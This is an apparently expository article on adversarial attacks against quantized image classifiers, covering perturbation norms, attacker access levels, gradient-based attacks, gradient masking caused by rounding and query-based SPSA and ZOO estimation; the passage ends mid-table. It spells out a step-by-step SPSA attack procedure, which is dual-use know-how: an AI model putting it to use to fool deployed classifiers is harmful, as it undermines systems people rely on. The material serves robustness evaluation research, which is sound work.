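# Gradient-free attacks on quantized neural networks: SPSA, zeroth-order optimisation and gradient masking

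## Adversarial examples, quantized networks and what an attacker can see

A quantized neural network stores and computes with rounded numbers, usually so that it fits into a phone or a small chip. As with other neural networks, an attacker can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The standard ways of finding such changes use the network's gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the output responds to each input value. Rounding can wipe out the gradient or make it misleading without removing the harmful inputs, which researchers call gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks avoid this problem by using only the network's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) and ZOO (zeroth order optimization), two such attacks that recur in research on quantized networks, estimate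 the slopes from those outputs.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Most experiments on quantized networks use image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. The image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which most papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

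An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) require the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′ to be at most some small ε, the perturbation limit. They note that papers differ on whether the network must have classified x correctly before the change.

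The distance is usually one of two norms of the change η = x′ − x:

- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(η₁² + η₂² + … ), summed over all the input values.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |ηᵢ|, however many values move.

A perturbation limit means little unless the norm and the pixel scale are known. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) limits several of its attacks on CIFAR-10 to ε = 0.03 in the L∞ norm. Since 0.03 × 255 = 7.65, the attacker can shift each colour value by at most seven whole levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 113 to 127. All 3,072 values can change at once. If each changes by the full 0.03, the L2 length of the change is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. The paper reports a measured length of 1.65 for an attack of this kind, and the small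 gap presumably comes from pixels too close to black or white to move the whole way. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same L2 length, √3 or about 1.73, but produces a white dot instead of a faint haze over the whole picture.

Attacks are usually scored by adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. It should be reported with the accuracy on unaltered images, because a network that starts at 79 per cent has fewer correct classifications to lose than one that starts at 89 per cent. Adversarial accuracy can also overstate robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that an attack can only supply an upper bound on robustness. When an attack fails on an image, a better search might still have succeeded, so the bound from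 a poor attack may be useless.

### Three levels of access

An attacker with full access knows the network's architecture and weights and can run backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. An attacker with score access can only submit inputs and read the class probabilities, and each submission counts as one query. An attacker with label-only access sees just the predicted class. Attacks that rely on labels need many more queries than those that use scores, because in an ordinary network a tiny change to the input nearly always changes the probabilities, but the label changes only when the input crosses the boundary into another class.

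Papers disagree on the names for these levels of access. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, a study of networks for microcontrollers, reserve "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the final decision and use "gray-box" for score access, which makes ZOO a gray-box attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of recent attacks, lists ZOO as black-box, and the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses that term for both score-based and decision-based attacks. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe a typical black-box attacker who sees the full output for as many inputs as they like, and treat label-only access as a harder special case. Bernhard and colleagues use "grey-box" more loosely, for several kinds of extra knowledge, including access to the training data. It is safer to name the access itself: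 full, score or label-only. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sorted attacks by the information they use, and argued that the difference matters in practice because real applications rarely reveal their scores.

An attacker may know a network's design but not the version that runs on a device's chip. As Bernhard and colleagues note, many products use well-known public architectures, so an attacker may have the full-precision original (with ordinary 32-bit numbers) and know nothing about how the manufacturer rounded it. The attacker can then use the original as a surrogate, attacking it in place of the target in the hope that the adversarial examples transfer.

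An attacker with full access can do everything that one with score access can, and can also use the gradient, so in principle the extra access can only help. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one as a warning that something is hiding the gradient.

### The gradient-based attacks that serve as a yardstick

The cheapest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse on input x with correct class y. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. One run of backpropagation gives the slope of this loss for every pixel value. FGSM discards the sizes of the slopes, keeps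 their signs, and moves each value by the whole limit in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The step is crude but often works, which Goodfellow and colleagues explain by the way many small changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.03, m = 0.01 and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is about 0.92, although each input contributes only 0.0003 on average. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when the L∞ limit stays the same. In their best-known demonstration, they changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, classified a photograph, using a step equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

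FGSM assumes that the slopes at the starting image hold all the way to the edge of the permitted region. The basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes them at each step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step, then clipped the image back to within ε of the original. At ε = 16, which they judged would look like slight noise if anyone noticed it at all, the attack took 20 steps. Iterating can make the attack much stronger. On a full-precision network for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Bernhard and colleagues found an adversarial accuracy of 29 per cent after FGSM and 5 per cent after BIM, both at ε = 0.03.

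Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the permitted region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so it gives no assurance about a network whose gradient is missing or wrong.

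The Carlini-Wagner attack asks a different question. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a limit and look for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification at all. In the L2 version the attack minimises

‖η‖₂² + c · f(x + η)

where f is positive while the network still prefers the correct class and drops to zero once another class has caught up. Bernhard and colleagues use a version that accepts any wrong class, with

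f(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), 0)

Here Z_i is the logit of class i, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, and y is the correct class. The constant c sets how heavily the attack weights misclassification relative to keeping the change small. The attack uses binary search to find a small c that still succeeds. A change of variables keeps every pixel in the valid range, between 0 and 1.

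This procedure does not cap the size of η. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network of Bernhard and colleagues, adversarial accuracy was 7 per cent after BIM and 3 per cent after Carlini-Wagner. But the successful Carlini-Wagner examples had an average L∞ change of 0.04, above the 0.03 limit on BIM, and an average L2 length of only 0.58, against 1.17 for BIM. Because the two attacks had different constraints, we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which was stronger.

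An attack with no limit on distortion should always reduce adversarial accuracy to zero, because it can turn the picture into one of something else. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distortion of such attacks, or setting a threshold and counting anything beyond it as a failed attack. If accuracy stays high after an attack without a limit, the search has failed, because a misclassified image certainly exists. ZOO takes its objective from the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its results should also be reported with their distortion or a threshold.

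### Rounding the network

A digital picture is already a rounded object, and attackers have to respect that. Carlini and Wagner search over continuous pixel values and then round the result to whole levels from 0 to 255. Their changes are so small that this can spoil an adversarial example, in which case they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Quantization applies the same kind of rounding inside the network, replacing real-valued weights or activations by a small set of evenly spaced values. (Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.)

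Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, used a rounding rule that Bernhard and colleagues later adopted for their 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks. For a number x between 0 and 1 and a width of n bits,

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

The rule stretches x to the range from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, rounds it to the nearest whole number and shrinks it back. That leaves 2ⁿ possible values, and the rounding step, the distance between two neighbours, is 1/(2ⁿ − 1). With n = 2 the possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1:

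| x | 3x | rounded | Q(x, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.49 | 1.47 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.667 |

The output stays constant as the input rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then jumps by a third between 0.49 and 0.51. The function is a staircase whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, so it provides no useful gradient for backpropagation.

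How much this matters to an attacker depends on what the designer rounds. Weight-only quantization rounds the weights but not the activations. Because weights can be negative, Zhou and colleagues first rescale them to the range from 0 to 1, apply Q, and then rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1, so a two-bit weight is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The weights are fixed once training ends and the activations aren't rounded, so a small change to the image still changes the output slightly. Full quantization rounds the activations as well. A small change can then disappear the first time an activation is rounded, or push an activation across a rounding threshold and become much larger. Even in their fully quantized networks, Bernhard and colleagues leave the input layer and the last layer unrounded. The class probabilities therefore look like ordinary decimals, although the network computes them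 from rounded activations.

Designers can round a network's values during training or afterwards. When rounding is part of training, the network computes its outputs with rounded values while the training program keeps and adjusts a real-valued copy of the weights. The adjustment needs a gradient, and rounding has no useful one, so the program uses a straight-through estimator (STE), which treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. The network adapts to the coarse values, which makes very low bit widths practical. On CIFAR-10, the fully quantized 2-bit network of Bernhard and colleagues reached 87 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, against 89 per cent at full precision; at one bit, accuracy fell to 79 per cent. Rounding a finished network takes less effort but usually goes no lower than 8 bits, where the loss of accuracy is slight. The CIFAR-10 network that Costa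 and Pinto converted this way went from 88.3 to 87.5 per cent.

Phones and microcontrollers mostly run networks of the second kind, with 8-bit integers, partly because memory is limited. A typical microcontroller in the STM32F4 series has at most 2 megabytes of permanent storage and 384 kilobytes of working memory. A network with a million weights needs 4 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, which does not fit, but only 1 megabyte at 8 bits. Smaller numbers also save battery power, because fetching them from memory takes less energy, and they speed up computation, because the processors have instructions that handle several small integers at once. Software is another reason to use 8 bits. TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and embedded devices, can convert networks to 8 bits after training, and its microcontroller version, which Costa and Pinto used, restricts networks to 8 or 16 bits.

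On a scale from 0 to 1, the rounding step is 1/255 for an 8-bit value and 1/3 for a 2-bit value, which is 85 times as coarse. Much of the research on attacks uses networks of one to four bits, so its results may not carry over to the integer networks used in actual devices.

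## Gradient masking: how rounding hides adversarial examples without removing them

A network masks its gradient when the gradient is missing or misleading although adversarial examples exist nearby. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave an attacker no useful gradient. One of their examples was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar stored picture. Its output stays constant until a different stored picture becomes the closest, so it has no useful gradient, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of it often fool the original. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used the term for gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. A manufacturer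 who rounds a network to save memory may mask its gradient by accident, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may come to rely on masking despite its designers' best efforts.

Gradient masking requires both an uninformative gradient and a nearby adversarial example. If a network's output is constant all around an image, its gradient there is also zero, but that region contains no adversarial example.

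### Obscurity: the adversarial examples an attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, expressed the difference between robustness and its appearance as a gap between two risks. The true adversarial risk of a network m with weights θ is

L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x

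Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average over images x with correct classes y. For each image, the formula takes the highest loss of any input within the perturbation limit. If the loss is 1 for a misclassification and 0 otherwise, L is the share of images that have at least one misclassified input within the limit. Computing L exactly is infeasible for most networks because the search would have to cover the whole region around every image.

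An evaluation instead runs one particular attack f, which returns a single input from that region. The risk measured with this attack is

L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m_θ(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

and adversarial accuracy is 1 − L̂. Since the attack's result is one of the inputs over which L takes the maximum, L̂ can never exceed L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the network's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

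Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly and 90 of them have an adversarial example within the limit. If an attack finds adversarial examples for only 30, the evaluator measures an adversarial accuracy of 70 per cent. The true figure is 10 per cent, so the obscurity is 0.6. If a second attack then succeeds on 80 images, the true figure can be at most 20 per cent, and the obscurity to the first attack must be at least 0.5. A better attack can thus prove that obscurity exists, but obscurity may still be present when every attack tried has failed. Uesato and colleagues call a network transparent if some computationally efficient attack leaves little obscurity.

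Papernot and colleagues measured such a gap in networks trained on adversarial examples. When training used ε = 0.15 and the attack used ε = 0.3, attacking the network directly succeeded on 10 per cent of images, while examples made on a surrogate succeeded on 39 per cent. Masking therefore hid adversarial examples from the direct attack for at least about 28 per cent of images. When training also used ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.9 and 1.3 per cent, which suggests that the same training method protected the network at that setting, at least against these two attacks.

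Obscurity means that an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. This can happen because the attack stops after too few steps, or because the network runs too slowly for a thorough search. Gradient masking is obscurity caused by the network's gradients.

### How rounding erases the gradient

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path from the output back to the input. Take a neuron that forms a weighted sum a = w·x, rounds it to h = Q(a) and passes h on to a later layer that computes a score s. The chain rule gives

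∂s/∂x = (∂s/∂h) · Q′(a) · w

The middle factor is the slope of the rounding staircase, which is nearly always zero because an activation almost never lands exactly on a jump. A single zero makes the product zero, however large the other slopes are. If every path through the network crosses a layer of rounded activations, the whole input gradient is zero. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) gives the staircase's slope as the reason exact gradients are unavailable for the 8-bit networks on small devices.

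A network with one rounded neuron shows the effect. It averages two pixel values, a = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and rounds the result to two bits, so that h is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The score is s = h − 0.5, and the network answers "cat" if the score is negative and "dog" if it is positive. For the input (0.48, 0.50), a is 0.49, h is 1/3 and s is −1/6, so the answer is "cat". The gradient for each pixel is 1 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, because the rounding step has zero slope there. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original picture, and BIM does the same at every step. But adding 0.03 to both pixels raises a to 0.52, which rounds to 2/3, and the answer becomes "dog".

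Without the rounding, the score would be a − 0.5, the gradient would be 0.5 for each pixel, and FGSM would succeed at once. Rounding changes what the attacker can learn from the gradient, but the two versions give the same answer for every input except a tie at exactly a = 0.5, so they have the same adversarial examples and the same true adversarial risk.

At an input where a = 0.34, near the middle of a flat stretch, no change of 0.03 per pixel can move a to the threshold at 0.5, so the network is truly robust there at this limit. The gradient is zero, as it was at a = 0.49.

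PGD starts from a random point, which in the two-pixel network already lies across the threshold about 22 per cent of the time. But if the neuron averaged 3,072 pixel values, random shifts of up to 0.03 would mostly cancel and typically move the average by about 0.0003, far less than the 0.01 needed to reach the threshold. A coordinated shift would still move the average by 0.03, but to find it an attacker would need to know which way to push each pixel.

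Even fine rounding makes the derivative zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow put a staircase function with 255 steps per unit in front of an ordinary vulnerable network. Plotted at normal size, the staircase looks like a straight line, and the network stays as sensitive as before apart from the loss of precision. Goodfellow was criticising CLEVER, a robustness score that samples gradients at random points near an input. The sampled gradients would all be zero, so the network would be rated as highly robust.

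Goodfellow also points out that every function computed on a digital computer is a step function, because the machine stores numbers with finitely many bits. Backpropagation works on ordinary networks because it evaluates a formula for the slope and ignores this rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the steps are so small that the formula usually describes the computed function well over a distance like ε, but it may not with two-bit activations.

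### The straight-through estimator and its errors

Networks trained with rounding come with a straight-through estimator, which gives each rounding operation a slope of 1 during backpropagation. Bengio and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, trace it to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, give the common version for values that the network also clips to a fixed range:

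∂J/∂a ≈ ∂J/∂h if a lies inside the range, and 0 otherwise

An attacker who obtains the training version of a network also gets this rule. Backpropagation then returns a non-zero gradient, which the Carlini-Wagner attack relied on in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments. If a network comes without an estimator, the attacker can add one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), for defences that put a non-differentiable filter in front of a classifier. They found that single steps were inexact but that many steps together still led to adversarial examples.

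In the cat-and-dog network the estimator gives 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for each pixel, which is the right direction. It can also give the wrong one, because it assigns the same slope to a neuron just below a threshold and to one far from any threshold. Consider a single input x = 0.49 that feeds two rounded neurons, with the score

s = Q(x, 2) − 2·Q(x − 0.16, 2) + 1/6

The class changes when the score becomes positive. The straight-through slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so an attack that uses this slope to raise the score will lower x.

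| x | Q(x, 2) | Q(x − 0.16, 2) | score with rounding | score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | +0.027 |
| 0.49 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −0.003 |
| 0.52 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1/6 | −0.033 |

Lowering x by 0.03 does not change the rounded network's classification. Raising x by 0.03 does, because it pushes the first neuron over its threshold while the second neuron's output stays the same. The estimator's gradient describes the unrounded network, where lowering x does change the classification.

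The mismatch becomes harder to interpret with more layers. Bengio and colleagues note that the straight-through estimator has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but may lose it through several. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) observe that the estimator's result is generally not the gradient of any function, so an attack that follows it may not be maximising any function. They also proved that, for a two-layer network with binary activations, using the slope of a clipped linear function as the stand-in reduces the training loss on average, whereas using the plain identity fails near certain minima. Their proof covers gradients for weights, averaged over data, but an attacker needs the gradient for one input.

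In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) varied one input value to a small network with weights and activations of −1 or 1, and plotted the outputs for two classes. They then did the same for the smoothed network whose gradient FGSM would use. The relative scores of the two classes differed so much between the two networks that the smoothed network's slope was of little help.

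The straight-through update can also change direction abruptly from one step to the next. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives an example with two rounded weights. As the first weight crosses 0.5, the update for the second weight switches from an increase to a decrease. The same can happen to two pixels that feed the same rounded neurons.

These errors shrink with the rounding step. *StableQAT* (2026) describes the harm to training as greatest at very low bit widths, and at 8 bits the estimator may be nearly exact. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared 32-bit classifiers of brain signals with simulated 8-bit versions that let gradients through the rounding. In one of its two network designs, the input gradients of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions, and PGD reduced the accuracy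 of both versions to about 23 per cent. Rounding to 8 bits therefore need not mislead an attacker who can build such a simulation, even though the exact gradient is missing at 8 bits, just as it is at 2.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues call masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", to separate it from cases where a network learns during training to make its gradient misleading. They name three kinds:

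- Shattered gradients are non-existent or incorrect, because the network contains a non-differentiable operation or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients arise when the network or its input changes at random each time it runs, so that one gradient describes only one random version.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, where a long product of slopes shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

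Rounding activations with a fixed rule shatters the gradient, but quantized networks can also show the other kinds of gradient masking. Some designs round up or down at random. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested a network that did this to the weights of one layer. They say it resists iterative attacks because an attack of n steps in effect faces n different networks. The direction that helped at one step may not help at the next.

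Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, classify one-bit networks as having vanishing gradients. They rule out stochastic gradients because the networks contain no randomness, and shattered gradients because the networks can learn from scratch. The argument holds for networks that round only their weights, but the second step seems too quick for networks with rounded activations. Those networks can learn because training replaces the exact gradient, which remains zero, with a straight-through one. The exact gradient can therefore be shattered while the substitute also vanishes.

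### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Weight-only quantization shouldn't shatter the input gradient, because the rounded weights are constants once training ends. Suppose rounding changes both weights of the two-pixel neuron from 0.5 to 1/3 and the activation stays unrounded. The output is then (x₁ + x₂)/3, which changes smoothly with either pixel and has an exact slope of 1/3. Rounding has changed the function and perhaps moved the boundary between the classes, but backpropagation computes the new function's gradient correctly. The same holds with more layers, as long as each one responds continuously to its input. Computing the input gradient doesn't require the estimator, which was needed to adjust the weights during training.

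Bernhard and colleagues argue that rounding activations causes gradient masking. Rounded activations either absorb a small change to the input or magnify it, so an attacker who estimates slopes from the outputs gets either zero or a hugely inflated value. Rounding can therefore spoil gradient estimates made from queries as well as remove the exact gradient. In their experiments, networks with only their weights rounded were about as easy to attack as full-precision ones, and signs of masking appeared only when the activations were rounded too.

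Gupta and Ajanthan nevertheless found masking in one-bit networks that rounded only the weights. They trace it partly to the last stage, where the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is the product

∂J/∂x = (p − y) · (∂Z/∂x)

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and Z is the list of logits. If the network is certain of the correct class, p equals y and the gradient is zero, however strongly the logits respond to the input. Galloway and colleagues observed logits about four times as large in one plain binary network as in its full-precision counterpart, and a factor of four can matter a great deal. With two classes and a lead of 5 for the correct logit, p falls short of 1 by 0.0067. With a lead of 20 it falls short by about two billionths. A computer working in 32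 bits stores that p as exactly 1, which sets the correct class's entry in p − y to zero and leaves only a minute entry for the other class. At still larger leads that entry disappears as well.

FGSM and L∞-bounded PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients do them little harm, but they fail when entries become exactly zero. When Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the logits of their weight-only quantized CIFAR-10 networks, which leaves every classification unchanged, PGD reduced accuracy to zero, showing that the adversarial examples were still there. These networks therefore met the definition of gradient masking, although their outputs varied continuously with the input. Weight rounding had contributed only indirectly, by producing weights that propagated signals poorly.

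Gupta and Ajanthan's result probably differs from Bernhard and colleagues' because the networks were designed differently. Bernhard and colleagues left the input layer and the last layer unrounded, while Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer of their CIFAR networks. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking when they tried one-bit networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In those networks, they kept the first and last layers in floating point and added scaling factors between layers.

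### Masked and also more robust

A masked network can also be robust. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, it can have a lower true risk than its rivals and still be obscure to a given attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that doesn't involve quantization, a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, its adversarial accuracy was 62 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 11 per cent under attacks built around its randomness and its way of combining predictions. Its obscurity to AutoAttack was therefore at least 51 percentage points, but even the best attacks did not reduce its accuracy to zero, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with a very small amount of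 robustness. An earlier version of their evaluation found less robustness because a bug let the changes exceed the limit, which makes a network look more masked and less robust than it is.

It is harder to tell whether the fully binarized networks of Bernhard and colleagues are robust or only masking their gradients. BIM did badly against them and SPSA did much better, which suggests masking. But SPSA still left 16 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it had reduced the full-precision network to zero, and the Carlini-Wagner attack also did slightly worse than usual. Bernhard and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the loss surface is hard to search. If they are right, the remaining 16 per cent is partly due to SPSA missing adversarial examples that exist. Coarse activations may also completely remove the effect of some small changes, as happened with the neuron at 0.34, and we can't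 separate the two explanations using these attacks.

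## Estimating a gradient from queries: SPSA, NES and ZOO

An attacker who can see a model's output scores can estimate slopes without backpropagation, by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. SPSA, NES (natural evolution strategies) and ZOO all do this, but they differ in how many pixel values they change at once and in how they use the estimates.

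### The two-point finite difference

For a function f of a single number, the two-point finite difference is

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h)

where h is the probe size. The function f(x) = x³ has slope 3 at x = 1. With h = 0.1 the formula gives (1.331 − 0.729) / 0.2 = 3.01. A one-sided version, (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, gives 3.31. The curve bends upwards, which raises f(x + h) and f(x − h) by the same amount, and the two-sided formula cancels this by subtraction. Its error shrinks with h², while the one-sided error shrinks only with h.

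Very small probes cause a different problem, because the formula also divides any error in the outputs by 2h. If each output may be off by 0.001, the slope may be off by 0.01 when h = 0.1 and by 10 when h = 0.0001. A defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) creates such errors deliberately. It randomly uses one of two nearly identical functions to answer each query. When the two queries of a pair get different functions, the estimated slope has an added error equal to the gap between the functions divided by the probe size.

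Measuring the slope for each input separately takes two queries per input, so a CIFAR-10 image with D = 3,072 inputs needs 6,144 queries for one gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 536,406 queries for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images. An iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

### SPSA: changing every pixel at once

James Spall proposed a gradient estimate that needs only two measurements, however many inputs there are, in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). It changes all the inputs together in a random direction. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes its use in timing a city's traffic lights. Adjusting one light at a time and measuring the traffic after each change would take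 years or decades. Spall expected small random changes to all the lights at once to cut this to several months.

For an image x, the method draws a direction v whose D entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate is

ĝ = (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δ) · v⁻¹

where δ is the probe size and v⁻¹ is the list of reciprocals 1/vᵢ. Entry i of the estimate is the change in f divided by 2δvᵢ, the change in input i. The formula therefore attributes the whole change in f to every input separately. That is wrong for any single direction, but the errors cancel when the directions are random. If f has slopes of 3 and 1 for two pixel values, the four possible directions give these estimates:

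| v | slope of f along v | estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | (4, 4) |

None of them is close to (3, 1), but their average is exactly (3, 1).

Each entry of v is 1 or −1, so v⁻¹ equals v. Spall's conditions for convergence still require the average of 1/|vᵢ| to be finite. Gaussian and uniform entries fail this condition because values close to zero have very large reciprocals.

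Uesato and colleagues turned the method into an attack that works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation limit ε of the original image.
2. Draw n random directions v₁, …, vₙ with entries of ±1.
3. Query the network at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ for each direction, which takes 2n queries, and compute the n estimates.
4. Average the estimates and move x against the average: x′ = x − α · (1/n) Σ ĝᵢ, where α is the step size.
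5. Project x′ back into the allowed region. With an L∞ limit, this means clipping every pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
6. Return to step 2, unless the attack has succeeded or has run out of steps.

Their main experiments used n = 8,192, δ = 0.01 and at most 100 steps. They chose such a large n to make the attack reliable, even though it required more queries.

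In practice they replaced the plain update in step 4 with Adam, a standard optimiser that they found usually converges faster. Adam keeps a running average of each input's estimated slope and another of the squared slope. It moves the input by α times the first average divided by the square root of the second. This division makes the step size largely independent of the slopes' overall scale, so tiny slopes don't stall the attack. Averaging the slopes also smooths out some of the noise from the random directions.

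### The margin loss

The function f that Uesato and colleagues minimise is the margin loss, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit:

f(x) = Z_y(x) − max_{j≠y} Z_j(x)

This difference is positive while the network scores the correct class y highest and negative once it misclassifies x. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same difference but cuts it off at zero. Uesato and colleagues let it go below zero and stopped each attack when it fell below −5, where the wrong class is clearly ahead.

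They preferred this loss to cross-entropy because logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. The difference is large when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 20. Its probability then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A probe that cuts the lead to 19.9 lowers the margin loss by 0.1 but leaves the computed cross-entropy at zero.

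An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin. The logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the constant cancels in the difference log p_y − log p_j. In the example, a 32-bit number can represent the other class's tiny probability, so the attacker recovers the lead of 20. The calculation fails if the network reports probabilities to only a few decimal places.

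### How accurate the estimate is

A smooth network is nearly linear over a short distance, so a linear function shows how large the error of SPSA is. Let f(x) = g·x + b, where g is the true gradient. The two queries then give

(f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δ) = g·v

for any probe size, and the estimate is ĝ = (g·v)v. Its entry for input i is

ĝᵢ = gᵢvᵢ² + Σ_{j≠i} gⱼvⱼvᵢ = gᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} gⱼvⱼvᵢ

because vᵢ² = 1. The product vⱼvᵢ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is right on average.

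The squared error of a single estimate is

‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖ĝ‖² − 2ĝ·g + ‖g‖² = D(g·v)² − 2(g·v)² + ‖g‖²

where the D comes from ‖v‖² = D. The average of (g·v)² is ‖g‖², again because the cross terms cancel. The average squared error is therefore (D − 2 + 1)‖g‖² = (D − 1)‖g‖². Averaging n independent estimates divides it by n, so

average of ‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖² = (D − 1)/n

In the two-pixel table, D is 2 and ‖g‖² is 10, and each of the four estimates does have a squared error of 10. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved that no other distribution of random directions does better if its estimate is also right on average and the probe is very small.

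An attacker cares more about the direction of the estimate than its length. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On average ĝ·g equals ‖g‖², while ‖ĝ‖² is larger than ‖g‖² by the squared error. The typical cosine is therefore about

1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/n)

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, this gives:

| directions n | squared error (D − 1)/n | typical cosine | angle to the true gradient |
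|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,071 | 0.02 | 89° |
| 128 | 24 | 0.20 | 78° |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 8,192 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 31° |

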